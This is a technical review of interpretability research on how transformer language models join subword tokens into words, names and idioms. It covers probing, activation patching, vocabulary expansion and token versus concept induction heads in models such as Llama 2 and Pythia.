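Busigin and Pinter's case for composition rests on the MLP responding smoothly to its input, where they would expect a lookup to behave differently. Whether that follows depends on what a lookup in an MLP would be. The retrieval account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who write the MLP, without its bias terms, as

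$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a pattern that the input may match, and each value $v_i$ is a stored vector that the MLP adds in proportion to the match. In the model studied, the nonlinearity $f$ turns negative matches into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Now take the purest possible lookup, with one key that responds to "po" followed by "or" and one value that holds the vector for "poor". Let the input be $x = o + a\,s$, where $o$ comes from "or", $s$ is the signal that attention writes for "po", and $a$ is its strength. If the key matches both parts, the MLP's output is

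$$(o \cdot k + a\, s \cdot k)\, v_{\text{poor}}$$

As $a$ grows, the output contains more of $v_{\text{poor}}$, and the hidden state turns gradually towards "poor". Scaling the output directly would have the same effect. This lookup would therefore also produce a smooth response. A smooth response would be evidence only against a lookup that returns either the whole word or nothing, which neither Geva and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues propose.

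Both groups describe something much looser than a dictionary. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer of their 16-layer model. In at least 68% of cases, the top-scoring token in the layer's summed output was not the top-scoring token of any single memory. They suspect that the model stores a few very common patterns whole and composes the rest. Kaplan and colleagues likewise call the lexicon "soft", because it builds a word from several vectors and may hold the same word in more than one layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents retrieval as one interpretation of a layer's summed output.

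Retrieval that adds up hundreds of stored vectors with graded weights is hard to tell from continuous composition. The substantive disagreement is over how specific those vectors are to individual words. If the keys that respond to "po|or" don't respond to other words ending in "or", the model has something like an entry for "poor". If the same keys respond to many words, and also to nonwords made from familiar pieces, a general rule describes the model better. Neither smoothness nor a match between the output and the word distinguishes these cases.

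### Adding the vectors of the pieces

The simplest general rule for combining the pieces of a word would be to add their vectors. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested how closely such sums match whole-word vectors in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected 3,432 English words that are single tokens in all six models and can also be split into two tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They ran the whole word and each piece through each model separately, then added the two pieces' hidden states at every layer. They used 2,745 of the words to fit a single rotation (strictly, any linear map that preserves lengths and angles) that aligned the sums with the whole-word vectors. They then counted how often the rotated sum was closest to the correct word's vector for the remaining 687 words.

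Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their absolute difference, but the models fell into three groups. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums match the whole words well at every layer. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, they match in the earlier layers but less well in later ones. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the match is only moderate for the initial token vectors and disappears almost immediately in the layers that follow. The versions of these models without instruction tuning show the same three patterns, so the differences arise in pretraining.

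When Llama instead reads both pieces together, the sum of their hidden states matches the whole word well in the middle layers. Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama has to process the pieces in the same context before simple addition works, and they suggest that this may reflect more memorization. But by the middle layers, the hidden state at the second piece may already represent the whole word. Adding the first piece's state would then only have to leave the word recognisable, so the good match would be weak evidence of how the model joined the pieces.

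In the test with separate pieces, the model could not join them, so a match shows that the two sets of vectors have similar geometry, not that the model adds vectors. The results still make a general rule more plausible for Gemma 2 than for Llama 3. In all six models, addition works better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots such as "limit". A mixture of the two accounts would fit this, with the models relying more on general rules for "prepared" and more on word-specific memory for "limit".

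### Why the word becomes readable only later

The patches show their effects at layers 1 and 2, but Kaplan and colleagues could rarely match a split word to its embedding before layer 4, and the match peaked around layer 15. These results are compatible because they measure different things. After a patch at layer 1, the model still runs almost all its layers before Busigin and Pinter score the result at layer 30. If a patch at layer 2 closes 80% of the gap, the hidden state there contains enough for the later layers to finish the word, even if it does not yet resemble the finished word.

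Reading the word from its embedding is harder because the hidden state has to match the embedding of "poor" better than any of the other 31,999 in the vocabulary. At the position of "or", the hidden state starts as the vector for "or", which remains in the sum as layers add their updates. The first MLP update can move the state towards "poor" without making "poor" the best match. More updates have to accumulate first, which also fits the finding that MLP outputs match the word a few layers before the hidden state does.

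Having the model repeat the word gives an intermediate result. The best vectors come from layers 5 to 7, because the run that reads the vector can finish assembling an incomplete word. Kaplan and colleagues also split words into as many as five pieces, and these words need more layers even by the patching measure.

If the outcome is largely settled by Layer 2, the hidden state there should predict whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a simple probe. They averaged the Layer 2 states separately for splits in the top and bottom fifths for canonicity, then scored new words along the direction between the two averages. Given one successful and one failed split, the probe ranks the successful one higher 94% of the time for words on their own, and 97% of the time when trained and tested on words in sentences. With shuffled labels, it does no better than chance.

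These figures leave out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are harder to tell apart. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from recognising the last piece. Several of the failures Busigin and Pinter describe end in a single letter, as in "show|n" and "media|n", and a Layer 2 hidden state still contains a lot of information about its own token. They kept each word's splits together when dividing the data, but this would not stop a probe from learning that splits ending in "n" usually fail. The patching experiments are better evidence for early assembly, because the two words in them share their last piece.

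### Words that the tokenizer splits itself

Canonicity requires a single-token version of the word, so the patching experiments use only English words that the model normally receives as a single token. Busigin and Pinter write that studying naturally split words would require a different reference vector or a test of the model's behaviour. They leave open whether the model builds these words in the same two steps.

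Kaplan and colleagues and Ferrando and Voita took measurements on naturally split words that give some evidence that attention helps join the pieces. There is less evidence for the MLP step, because Kaplan and colleagues also used single-token words, either misspelled or artificially split, when they matched and removed MLP outputs.

The restriction also affects the argument over retrieval. In training, Llama 2 received "poor" as one token and would rarely, if ever, have received it as "po|or". It had little chance to learn a key for that sequence, so its success must come largely from generalising. By contrast, the model received "un|h|appiness" as the same three tokens nearly every time the word appeared in that form, so word-specific memory could well play a larger part there. The experiments that support composition may therefore have used the words for which composition is most likely.

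## Which units are assembled: word parts, words, names and phrases

A tokenizer determines the pieces that a model receives, but which sequences of pieces the model's layers will join is not fixed in advance. The implicit vocabulary formed by these joined sequences might contain only words, or it might also include word fragments, names such as "Neil Young" and phrases such as "break a leg".

### Neurons that respond to compound words

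The earliest evidence came from single neurons, the individual dimensions of an MLP's wide middle layer. The researchers who introduced the term "detokenization" in 2022 studied specially constructed models. According to a summary by Feucht and colleagues, these models had early-layer neurons that fire on the last tokens of multi-token words, names of famous people, compound words and LaTeX commands (used to format scientific papers). One such neuron fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending".

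In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in Pythia, a family of standard transformers. They chose 21 compounds, including "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something quite different together than apart. For each compound, they searched for neurons that fire on the pair but not on either word in other contexts. They found many that distinguished these cases almost perfectly.

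On a much wider sample of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A single neuron is therefore poor evidence that a compound is present, but combinations of neurons are much better. When Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three neurons from one layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence they observed. Each of the three neurons also fires on other sequences, but they rarely fire on the same ones.

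This coding lets a layer represent far more sequences than it has neurons. It works well here because only one sequence of a given length can end at any position, so the codes for different compounds never have to be active together. It also suggests how specific an MLP's memories are. In Pythia, no single neuron is an entry for "social security", but a particular combination of neurons comes close. The evidence for these compounds comes from activations, though, so it shows that later layers could distinguish a compound from its parts but doesn't show whether they do.

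### How facts collect at the end of a name

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) measured what the hidden state at the last token of a subject's name contains besides the name itself. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each that the models complete correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They applied the unembedding to this hidden state, took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary entries, and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top entries in GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

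At the last token of the subject's name, the share of related entries rises through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at the first token or at the token after the name. Little of this comes from the input embeddings, since averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens gives a share of 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Geva and colleagues removed the updates of the attention layers and the MLPs in turn, and concluded that the early MLPs supply most of the added information. The models also depend on information from the subject's tokens to answer correctly. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%.

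MLPs may not play the same role in all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last subject token.

Collecting facts about a subject is also a different process from joining its tokens. A single-token name has nothing to join, but the model still has to retrieve facts about what it refers to. These results establish that the end of a name is the place to look for a vector that represents the whole name. Later work often starts from this finding. For example, *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) uses the last token's hidden state as the vector for an entity. It gives the model each sentence twice and takes the vector from the name's occurrence in the second copy, so that the vector can also reflect what follows the name.

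Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can write out a multi-token name from such a vector. They used a task vector, an added activation that prompts the model to perform a particular task, and found that models could consistently produce the names, including names unseen during training. This suggests that hidden states can carry names that the implicit vocabulary does not contain, so producing a name successfully does not necessarily mean that it is a stored entry.

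### Token erasure

Using probes, Feucht and colleagues found that the current and preceding tokens become hard to read from the hidden state at the end of a name or a word split into several tokens. They had expected the opposite, that the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" would contain some trace of "Star".

They trained one probe for each layer and each offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead, on 428,000 tokens of mixed text. The first test used the subjects of 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 completes correctly. To check that the short, uniform prompts had not caused the drop, they repeated the test on names and multi-token words in Wikipedia articles and found the same drop.

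When the subject is a single token, the probes recover the preceding token almost 100% of the time. That token lies outside the name, unlike the token before "Wars". Whether the hidden state at the end of a name loses a nearby token therefore depends on whether that token is inside the name, as expected if the model has grouped the name's tokens.

The information is probably still there, even though the linear probe failed to recover it. Canonical tokenization always splits "northeastern" into the same four pieces, so any vector that identifies the word is enough to recover the pieces, provided the split is known. Llama 2 can often recover them itself. In the repetition test of Kaplan and colleagues, it wrote out most multi-token words in full from a single early-layer vector.

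A change of format would explain both results. A probe learns one direction for each token from ordinary text, where most positions do not end a name or a multi-token word. If the model encodes "Star" differently once it belongs to "Star Wars", the probe will miss it. Feucht and colleagues checked whether the probes' training data contained too few names, and found that the names and the other test sequences were about equally rare there. This makes lack of exposure an unlikely cause but does not rule out a change of format. A probe trained only on the last tokens of names and split words would better test whether any linear trace of the pieces remains.

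### Turning erasure into a list of units

If erasure marks the end of a unit, it should be possible to run the test in reverse and use erasure to find units that nobody has specified in advance. Feucht and colleagues define

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}_{t,i} - P^{(9)}_{t,i}$$

where $P^{(\ell)}_{t,i}$ is the probability that the layer-$\ell$ probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. A positive value means that the token has become harder to read between layers 1 and 9. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, take the changes at offsets −1 and −2 for every position in the sequence. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the sum of the changes for tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the sum for tokens before it. The erasure score is

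$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

The score rises when the model loses tokens inside the sequence and falls when it loses tokens outside it. Dividing by the number of changes counted allows comparison between sequences of different lengths.

Llama 2 receives "to Calgary" as "to", "Cal", "g" and "ary". In an example with invented values, at "ary" the probability of "ary" itself falls by 0.6, that of "g" by 0.8 and that of "Cal" by 0.7. At "g", the probability of "Cal" falls by 0.1, and all other changes are zero.

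| Sequence | Numerator | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal, g, ary | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.2 | 7 | 0.31 |
| to, Cal, g, ary | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.2 | 9 | 0.24 |
| g, ary | 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Cal, g | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |
| ary | 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −0.9 | 3 | −0.30 |

The segmentation algorithm scores every possible sequence in a document. It then goes through them from highest to lowest score, accepting each one that does not overlap a sequence it has already accepted, until it has covered the document. Here it would accept "Cal, g, ary", reject every other sequence that shares a token with it, and leave "to" on its own.

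A high score can reflect information that arrives from outside the sequence as well as information lost within it. For a two-token sequence, the score adds two of the five changes and subtracts the other three, so loss alone could produce a score of at most 0.4. Yet "storm", which has two tokens, averages 0.72. The tokens before "storm" must have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9, because subtracting a negative change raises the score.

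### What the list contains

In a paragraph about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, Llama 2's highest-scoring sequences are "dramatic", "twists" and "low bass". Lower-scoring sequences include "Monk'", with a stray apostrophe, and ", and fast whole".

Feucht and colleagues segmented 500 Wikipedia articles in this way and kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once. They found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. "Mediterranean", "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic" were near the top of the list, but so were fragments such as "enn State" and "Eurocop". On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the share was about 30%. For Llama 3 8B, they found about 900 sequences in the Wikipedia articles, and only 5% were multi-token words or named entities.

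The method also had very low recall, finding less than 2% of the multi-token words and entities for Llama 2 and about 0.1% or less for Llama 3. The Llama 2 figure comes from comparing layer 1 with layer 9. With layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 as the endpoint, recall drops to 0.2% or 0.3%, although precision hardly changes. The list is therefore more useful as evidence that some words and names leave a recognisable trace than as an inventory of what the model has joined.

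Many of the Llama 3 sequences are longer expressions, such as "gold medalists", "by per capita income" and "thank you for your understanding". On the Pile, they include "tl;dr" and "ugly workaround". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's larger tokenizer vocabulary leaves fewer words to assemble and shifts the implicit vocabulary towards longer expressions and pieces of code.

This is plausible, but the lists are weak evidence for it. The probes show erasure at the ends of multi-token words in Llama 3 too, so the score misses words that the model does treat in the expected way. Several of the long sequences are stock Wikipedia text, such as "1992 births", "may refer to:" and "External links". Others begin in the middle of a word, like "ate women's football". In one article about a swimmer, the top sequence for Llama 3 was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented" and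 an opening quotation mark. Some of these may be predictable strings rather than units of meaning. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell an unexpected unit from an error without a reference list of the model's true units. The two Llama models also differ in more than their tokenizers, so a fair test would train models that differ only in vocabulary size.

### Fragments that form before the whole word

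Mehta and colleagues have clearer evidence for units smaller than a word. They applied the repetition test to every run of neighbouring tokens within a word, reading each run from the hidden state at its last token. For example, Qwen3 receives "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". The model could already repeat "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in layer 1, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" in layer 5. They call this subword detokenization and report the same progression in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

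They conclude that the internal lexicon is compositional, with the model forming fragments first and then combining them into whole words. This order fits the patching experiments on Llama 2, in which information about the first piece of a long word travelled partly through the middle positions. But the repetition test alone can't show that the model builds "Layla" out of "Lay". The position of "ay" can hold no more than "Lay" because the causal mask hides later tokens from it, and the last position could still collect "L" and "ay" separately.

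Mehta and colleagues obtained two to three times as many items when they admitted fragments as well as whole words. Many of these fragments have no meaning of their own, so a model's ability to repeat a string from one vector does not show that the string is a word in its lexicon.

### Using a fused vector as a token

Vocabulary expansion is a more demanding test of whether a hidden state represents a whole word. If it does, a new vocabulary entry made from that state should be able to replace the word's pieces in the text without changing how the model behaves. Later positions could then no longer attend to the pieces, so the model would have to rely on the single vector.

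Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B. For each word that the model could repeat, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer that worked. They used existing single-token words to learn one rotation from that layer's hidden states to the input embeddings and another to the unembedding. Applying these rotations to the new word's hidden state gave the word an input vector and an output vector. They then trained two small correction matrices, shared by all the new words, on 20 million tokens with the rest of the model frozen. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure starting from the average of the pieces' embeddings.

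The evaluation measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. When the next word was a new vocabulary entry, either that entry or the first piece of its old spelling counted as correct.

| Text | Positions | Original model | Average of pieces | Fused vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | before new entries | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| English Wikipedia | all | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
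| Biomedical abstracts | before new entries | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | all | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | before new entries | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | all | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Fused vectors reduce the number of input tokens by 10.5% to 14.5% and keep overall accuracy within about half a percentage point of the original. Both methods received the same corrections, so training alone cannot explain the advantage over averaging. The Arabic result is the most striking, but it covers a selected group, because the model had passed the repetition test on only 16% of the Arabic candidates.

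The vectors work less well as outputs. On English Wikipedia, the model predicted the new entry itself only 17.1% of the time, and many of its correct predictions were still the first piece of the old spelling. Mehta and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Qwen3. Most of their expanded models achieved less than half the token savings that the new entries made possible when they generated text.

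Mehta and colleagues extended the test to fourteen languages, tuning only the embeddings of the new entries. For most languages in non-Latin scripts, fused vectors outperformed the alternatives on topic classification and reading comprehension, by about 20 points in several cases. For languages in the Latin script, averaging the pieces worked best. One likely reason is that the pieces of Latin-script words are larger and already carry some meaning. Odia text needs about ten times as many tokens as the same text in English, and many of these tokens cover so little of a word that their average carries little information about the word.

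Fragments make poorer entries than whole words, at least for reading comprehension:

| Language | Original model | Whole words added | Fragments also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Odia | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Burmese | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% |

One would expect this if later layers use whole words most readily. A fragment's hidden state also depends on the word it came from. The "the" in "they" and the "the" in "either" give different vectors, but the expanded model has to use one vector for both. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because adding fragments also replaces much more of the original text and can disrupt how other words are split. If "elop" is added to the vocabulary, the tokenizer may cut "development" into "de", "v", "elop", "ment" instead of "deve", "lop", "ment". Excluding fragments shorter than three characters raised the Gujarati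 score by 13 to 15 points.

### Idioms

Idioms are a useful test of whether a model assembles units larger than a word, because an idiom's meaning does not follow from its parts. No general rule derives "die" from separate representations of "kick", "the" and "bucket", so a model that understands the phrase must have learned something about that particular sequence.

Oh et al. (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied 245 idioms that also have a plausible literal meaning, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B. They placed each idiom in an unfinished sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuations such as "old" or "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" or "mad" fit the literal one. They added up the probabilities of 20 such continuations for each reading.

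They then replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. In the first three or four layers, this made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 had the largest effect, lowering the figurative score by 0.30 and raising the literal score by 0.16. From layer 4 onward, the replacements had almost no effect. In layer 1, the same intervention did significantly less harm to plain paraphrases, such as "He would die", so the effect on idioms is not just general damage to the sentence.

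Oh and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, copying the activations of the early MLPs and the most important heads from the idiom into a literal paraphrase, such as "kick the container". The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29. Copying random components changed almost nothing. The effect varied widely from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of around 0.5.

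Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, locates this more precisely, but from only eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B. He compared the hidden state at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with that of "That was easy". By layer 4 their cosine similarity is about 0.6, while the similarity between "That was easy" and near-copies of the idiom, such as "That was a slice of cake", stays below 0.45. He then replaced individual connections between components with those from the near-copies to find which ones the similarity depends on.

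Almost all the attention that mattered was at the idiom's last token and in layers 0 to 2, before the figurative meaning appears in layers 3 to 5. Models assemble split words in a similar way, with attention first bringing the pieces together and the MLPs then combining them. One head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms. It scores particular pairs of words highly. For example, "bucket" attends to "kicked" much more strongly than to "missed" or "faced". Kamoda and colleagues found the same kind of selectivity in GPT-2, where "iens" attends most strongly to "sap".

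Gomes measured success by similarity to a single paraphrase and set the thresholds for including a connection partly by judgement. Still, Oh and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the early layers using different models, measures and interventions.

A model still seems to keep the literal meanings of an idiom's words alongside the figurative meaning of the whole. Oh and colleagues found that the hidden state at "because", the token after the idiom, comes to favour the figurative reading from the middle layers on, while a more direct route to the final prediction favours the literal reading. A model needs both because a phrase such as "kick the bucket" is sometimes meant literally.

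### Where the evidence for phrases is thinner

The evidence is strongest for split words. Researchers have measured retrieval rates over thousands of items, run patching experiments in twelve models, and added new vocabulary entries that work in running text. The evidence is weaker for idioms, because the interventions test whether the model has access to a figurative meaning, not whether one vector can stand in for the whole phrase. Names fall in between. Probes show that token information is lost at the end of a name, and models can write out a name from a vector, but much of the intervention work concerns facts about the person or thing named.

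The evidence for assembly is weakest for ordinary compounds. The neurons for "social security" and the other 20 compounds show that early layers can distinguish a compound from its parts, but a model might do the same for any frequent pair of words. Busigin and Pinter's patching experiment offers a possible test. In Llama 2, their patch had a much weaker effect on two-word sequences than on split words, but they used sequences such as "the cat", which a model wouldn't be expected to store as a unit. Running the same test on both "social security" and "the cat" would show whether the model processes fixed phrases more like words or like ordinary adjacent words. Mehta and colleagues suggest adding vocabulary entries that span several words as another test, but leave this to future work.

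## How later layers use whole words while keeping the tokens

If later layers use whole words, some attention heads should fetch the vector at the end of a word and pass it on. Copying is a convenient task for finding such heads because a model can repeat text one token or one word at a time.

### Copying one token at a time

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again, the head raises the probability of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers. In the first, a head attends from B to the previous token and stores information about A at B's position. In the second, the induction head at the later A finds the position that holds this information and copies B from it.

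Such a head can copy any sequence, including nonsense, because it relies only on which token came next the last time the current one appeared. It is little use for translation because French and English words usually consist of different tokens, and often different numbers of them, so there may be no next token to copy.

### Finding heads that carry a whole word

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They call these concept induction heads and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

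The bird name "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", can illustrate their test. The prompt begins with random tokens, the last of which is "bar", followed by "waxwing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w". The model should now predict "ax". In a second prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so the model has no "waxwing" to copy.

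Feucht and colleagues take one head's output at the second "bar" in the first prompt and patch it into the same position in the second. They then measure how much more likely "ax" becomes after "w". For a head $h$ and a set of names $C$, the concept copying score is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{no patch})\Big]$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the name $c$. At "bar", the next token is "w", and the prompt already supplies it. A head that carried only the next token would therefore do little for "ax". To find token heads, Feucht and colleagues use random tokens in place of the name and measure the rise in the probability of the first one.

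The two scores identify mostly different heads. Across all heads, they are uncorrelated in Llama 3 and negatively correlated in the other three models. Concept heads are mainly in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers.

A head might also score well by copying several tokens at once, whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring the effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third as large as for names, so this kind of copying is an unlikely explanation. But a head could still score well without carrying the exact word. If it carried only the information that a bird comes next, "ax" would also become more likely after "w".

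The effects of single heads are also tiny. The top concept head in Llama 2 raises the probability of the second token by an average of 0.11 percentage points, and the next head's score is about a tenth of that. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but other tests are needed to show that the model relies on these heads.

### Where the heads attend

If concept heads fetch whole words, they should attend to a word's last token, where the whole word is available. In the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane", the last word consists of "window", "p" and "ane". When Llama 2 is repeating the phrase and reaches the "the" before "windowpane", its top token heads attend to "window", the token they are about to copy, while its top concept heads attend to "ane".

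To measure this more widely, Feucht and colleagues placed names of two to five tokens after random tokens, repeated the random tokens, and recorded how much each head attended to the last token of the name:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} A_h[x'_n, c_m]$$

Here $x'_n$ is the last repeated random token and $c_m$ is the last token of the name. $A_h$ is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector and rescaled so that the weights sum to one. The corresponding score for token heads measures attention to the next token in a random sequence.

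In Llama 2 7B, the attention score correlates with the patching score at 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying. Squared, these correlations mean that the two scores share about 40% and 19% of their variation across heads. The link is weaker for concept copying partly because attention can spread over a word's tokens, as "windowp" may already be enough to suggest "windowpane", and partly because some heads copy both tokens and concepts. For example, head 2 in layer 11 has the third-highest token copying score in Llama 2, yet it attends to "ane" in "windowpane".

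### Removing one kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then removed groups of heads by replacing their outputs with average values. They gave the models a numbered list of ten words and the start of a second list that translated the words into English, repeated them or changed them in some other way. For translations, synonyms and antonyms, they left out pairs that share a first token, so that copying a token could not produce the right answer.

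Llama 2 7B gave the clearest results:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

General damage to the model cannot explain this pattern, because each removal leaves intact a task that the other ruins. The model can still copy English words after either removal, presumably because it can copy them by either route. The test also isn't circular, because Feucht and colleagues chose the concept heads for their effect on copied names and then found that they mattered for translation.

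However, the concept heads seem to fetch word meanings in general, not only those of split words. When Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on words of a fixed length, removing concept heads also harmed the translation of single-token French words, though less than it harmed the translation of words of two or three tokens. Only the results for the longer words are relevant to assembly, because their meaning has to come from several tokens.

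Feucht and colleagues compare the two routes to how people read. Some people with brain injuries can understand words but can't access their spelling or sound, and one such patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot". Llama 2 makes similar errors without its top 32 token heads, about 3% of all its heads. When asked to repeat a long sentence by Vladimir Nabokov, it paraphrased, changing "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". The rest of the sentence kept its rare words, such as "opalescent", but in a different order. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. These single examples don't show how often the effect occurs, and in the other three models the altered code was no longer equivalent to the original.

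### Less separation in Pythia and OLMo

Removing the token heads also made Pythia worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Its paraphrase of the Nabokov sentence was poor with 32 heads removed and close to the original with 16 removed. Removing the concept heads made OLMo 2 worse at copying random tokens, so the two groups probably overlap more in that model than in the Llama models.

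Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for Pythia's results. They suggest that its token heads and concept heads may still be partly fused, because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. Consistent with this, some of OLMo's top concept heads began as token heads earlier in training.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, found a similar order when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages. After 9.5 billion tokens, the model could repeat a word with 94% accuracy. At around 11 billion, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations. Until then, it often copied when it should have translated, and some errors show it using the token route. For the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), it copied the first token, "irr", and continued in French with "irréparable".

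Pythia trained for far longer than this, so it had time to learn both abilities. This is some evidence that the cause isn't simply too little training. But Pythia trained on mostly English text, and a model may be able to translate long before it uses separate heads to do so.

### What the concept heads pass on

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether concept heads carry a word's spelling or only its meaning. They ran Llama 2 on a prompt that asks for a translation from Spanish into Italian, and patched the outputs of its top 80 concept heads into a prompt that asks for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to write the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. When that word meant "child", for instance, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

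The patched vectors therefore determined which word the model wrote, but not its spelling in Italian. The language appears to come partly from other heads, called function vector heads, which carry information about the task. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the word but wrote it in English. The same patch from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one did not change the language, so the two kinds of head do not always separate word from language in this way.

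The patch shows that the model uses these vectors. For translation, the later layers use them as something closer to a meaning than to a vocabulary entry with a fixed spelling.

### How the tokens survive

Exact copying is mostly compatible with token erasure at the last position of a word, because the earlier tokens keep their own positions. Token heads can fetch the "window" and "p" of "windowpane" from those positions.

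The model has to copy the remaining token, "ane", from the position where probes can no longer detect it. The model may not need to read it there, because "windowp" has few other endings. Alternatively, the token heads may be able to read a form of the token that the probes missed.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, provide some evidence for this second possibility. Two matrices in each attention head, the value matrix $V_h$ and the output matrix $O_h$, determine what the head extracts from a hidden state and writes elsewhere. Adding up their products for the top 80 heads of one kind gives a single linear map:

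$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

They applied this map to the hidden states at the last tokens of words in Llama 2 7B, then tested analogies by adding and subtracting the results. With the map from the concept heads, Athens − Greece + China is closest to Beijing. Accuracy on such analogies is 80%, compared with 47% for the unaltered hidden states. The map from the token heads works better for changes in written form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

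The same hidden state can therefore hold both a word's meaning and information about its form, and the two kinds of head extract different parts of it. The result is only suggestive for split words, because the analogies include many common words that are probably single tokens, to which erasure does not apply, and the results are not broken down by number of tokens. The token map might also extract a general feature such as "ends in -ing" without identifying the exact tokens. Running it only on the last positions of split words would be a stronger test.

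### Turning words back into tokens

A subword model has to write a split word one token at a time, even if it represents the word as a unit. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes neurons near the output that seem to help with this, a role the paper calls "re-tokenization". One neuron in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "st|rag|glers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", as in "n|app|ies". Each neuron acts like an extra entry in the output vocabulary that is available only in certain contexts.

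Elhage and colleagues describe these findings as very preliminary. Their models use a modified activation function, chosen to make neurons easier to interpret, and they did not look systematically for the same neurons in standard models. They later cautioned that the text on which a neuron fires most strongly does not show what the neuron does at weaker activations, which matters for a neuron that fires on a token as common as "n".

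Such a neuron could also have simply learned that "rag" often follows "st" in certain contexts, without receiving any representation of "stragglers". To rule this out, researchers would have to patch a representation of the word into another context and check whether the neuron then promotes "rag" after "st".

The concept copying test comes close to the first half of that experiment. Patching a head's output at "bar" makes the model more likely to predict "ax" one position later, when the token there is "w". Some part of the model must therefore use information about the coming word to predict its second token. The test does not identify which neurons do this, or whether they are in the last layers.

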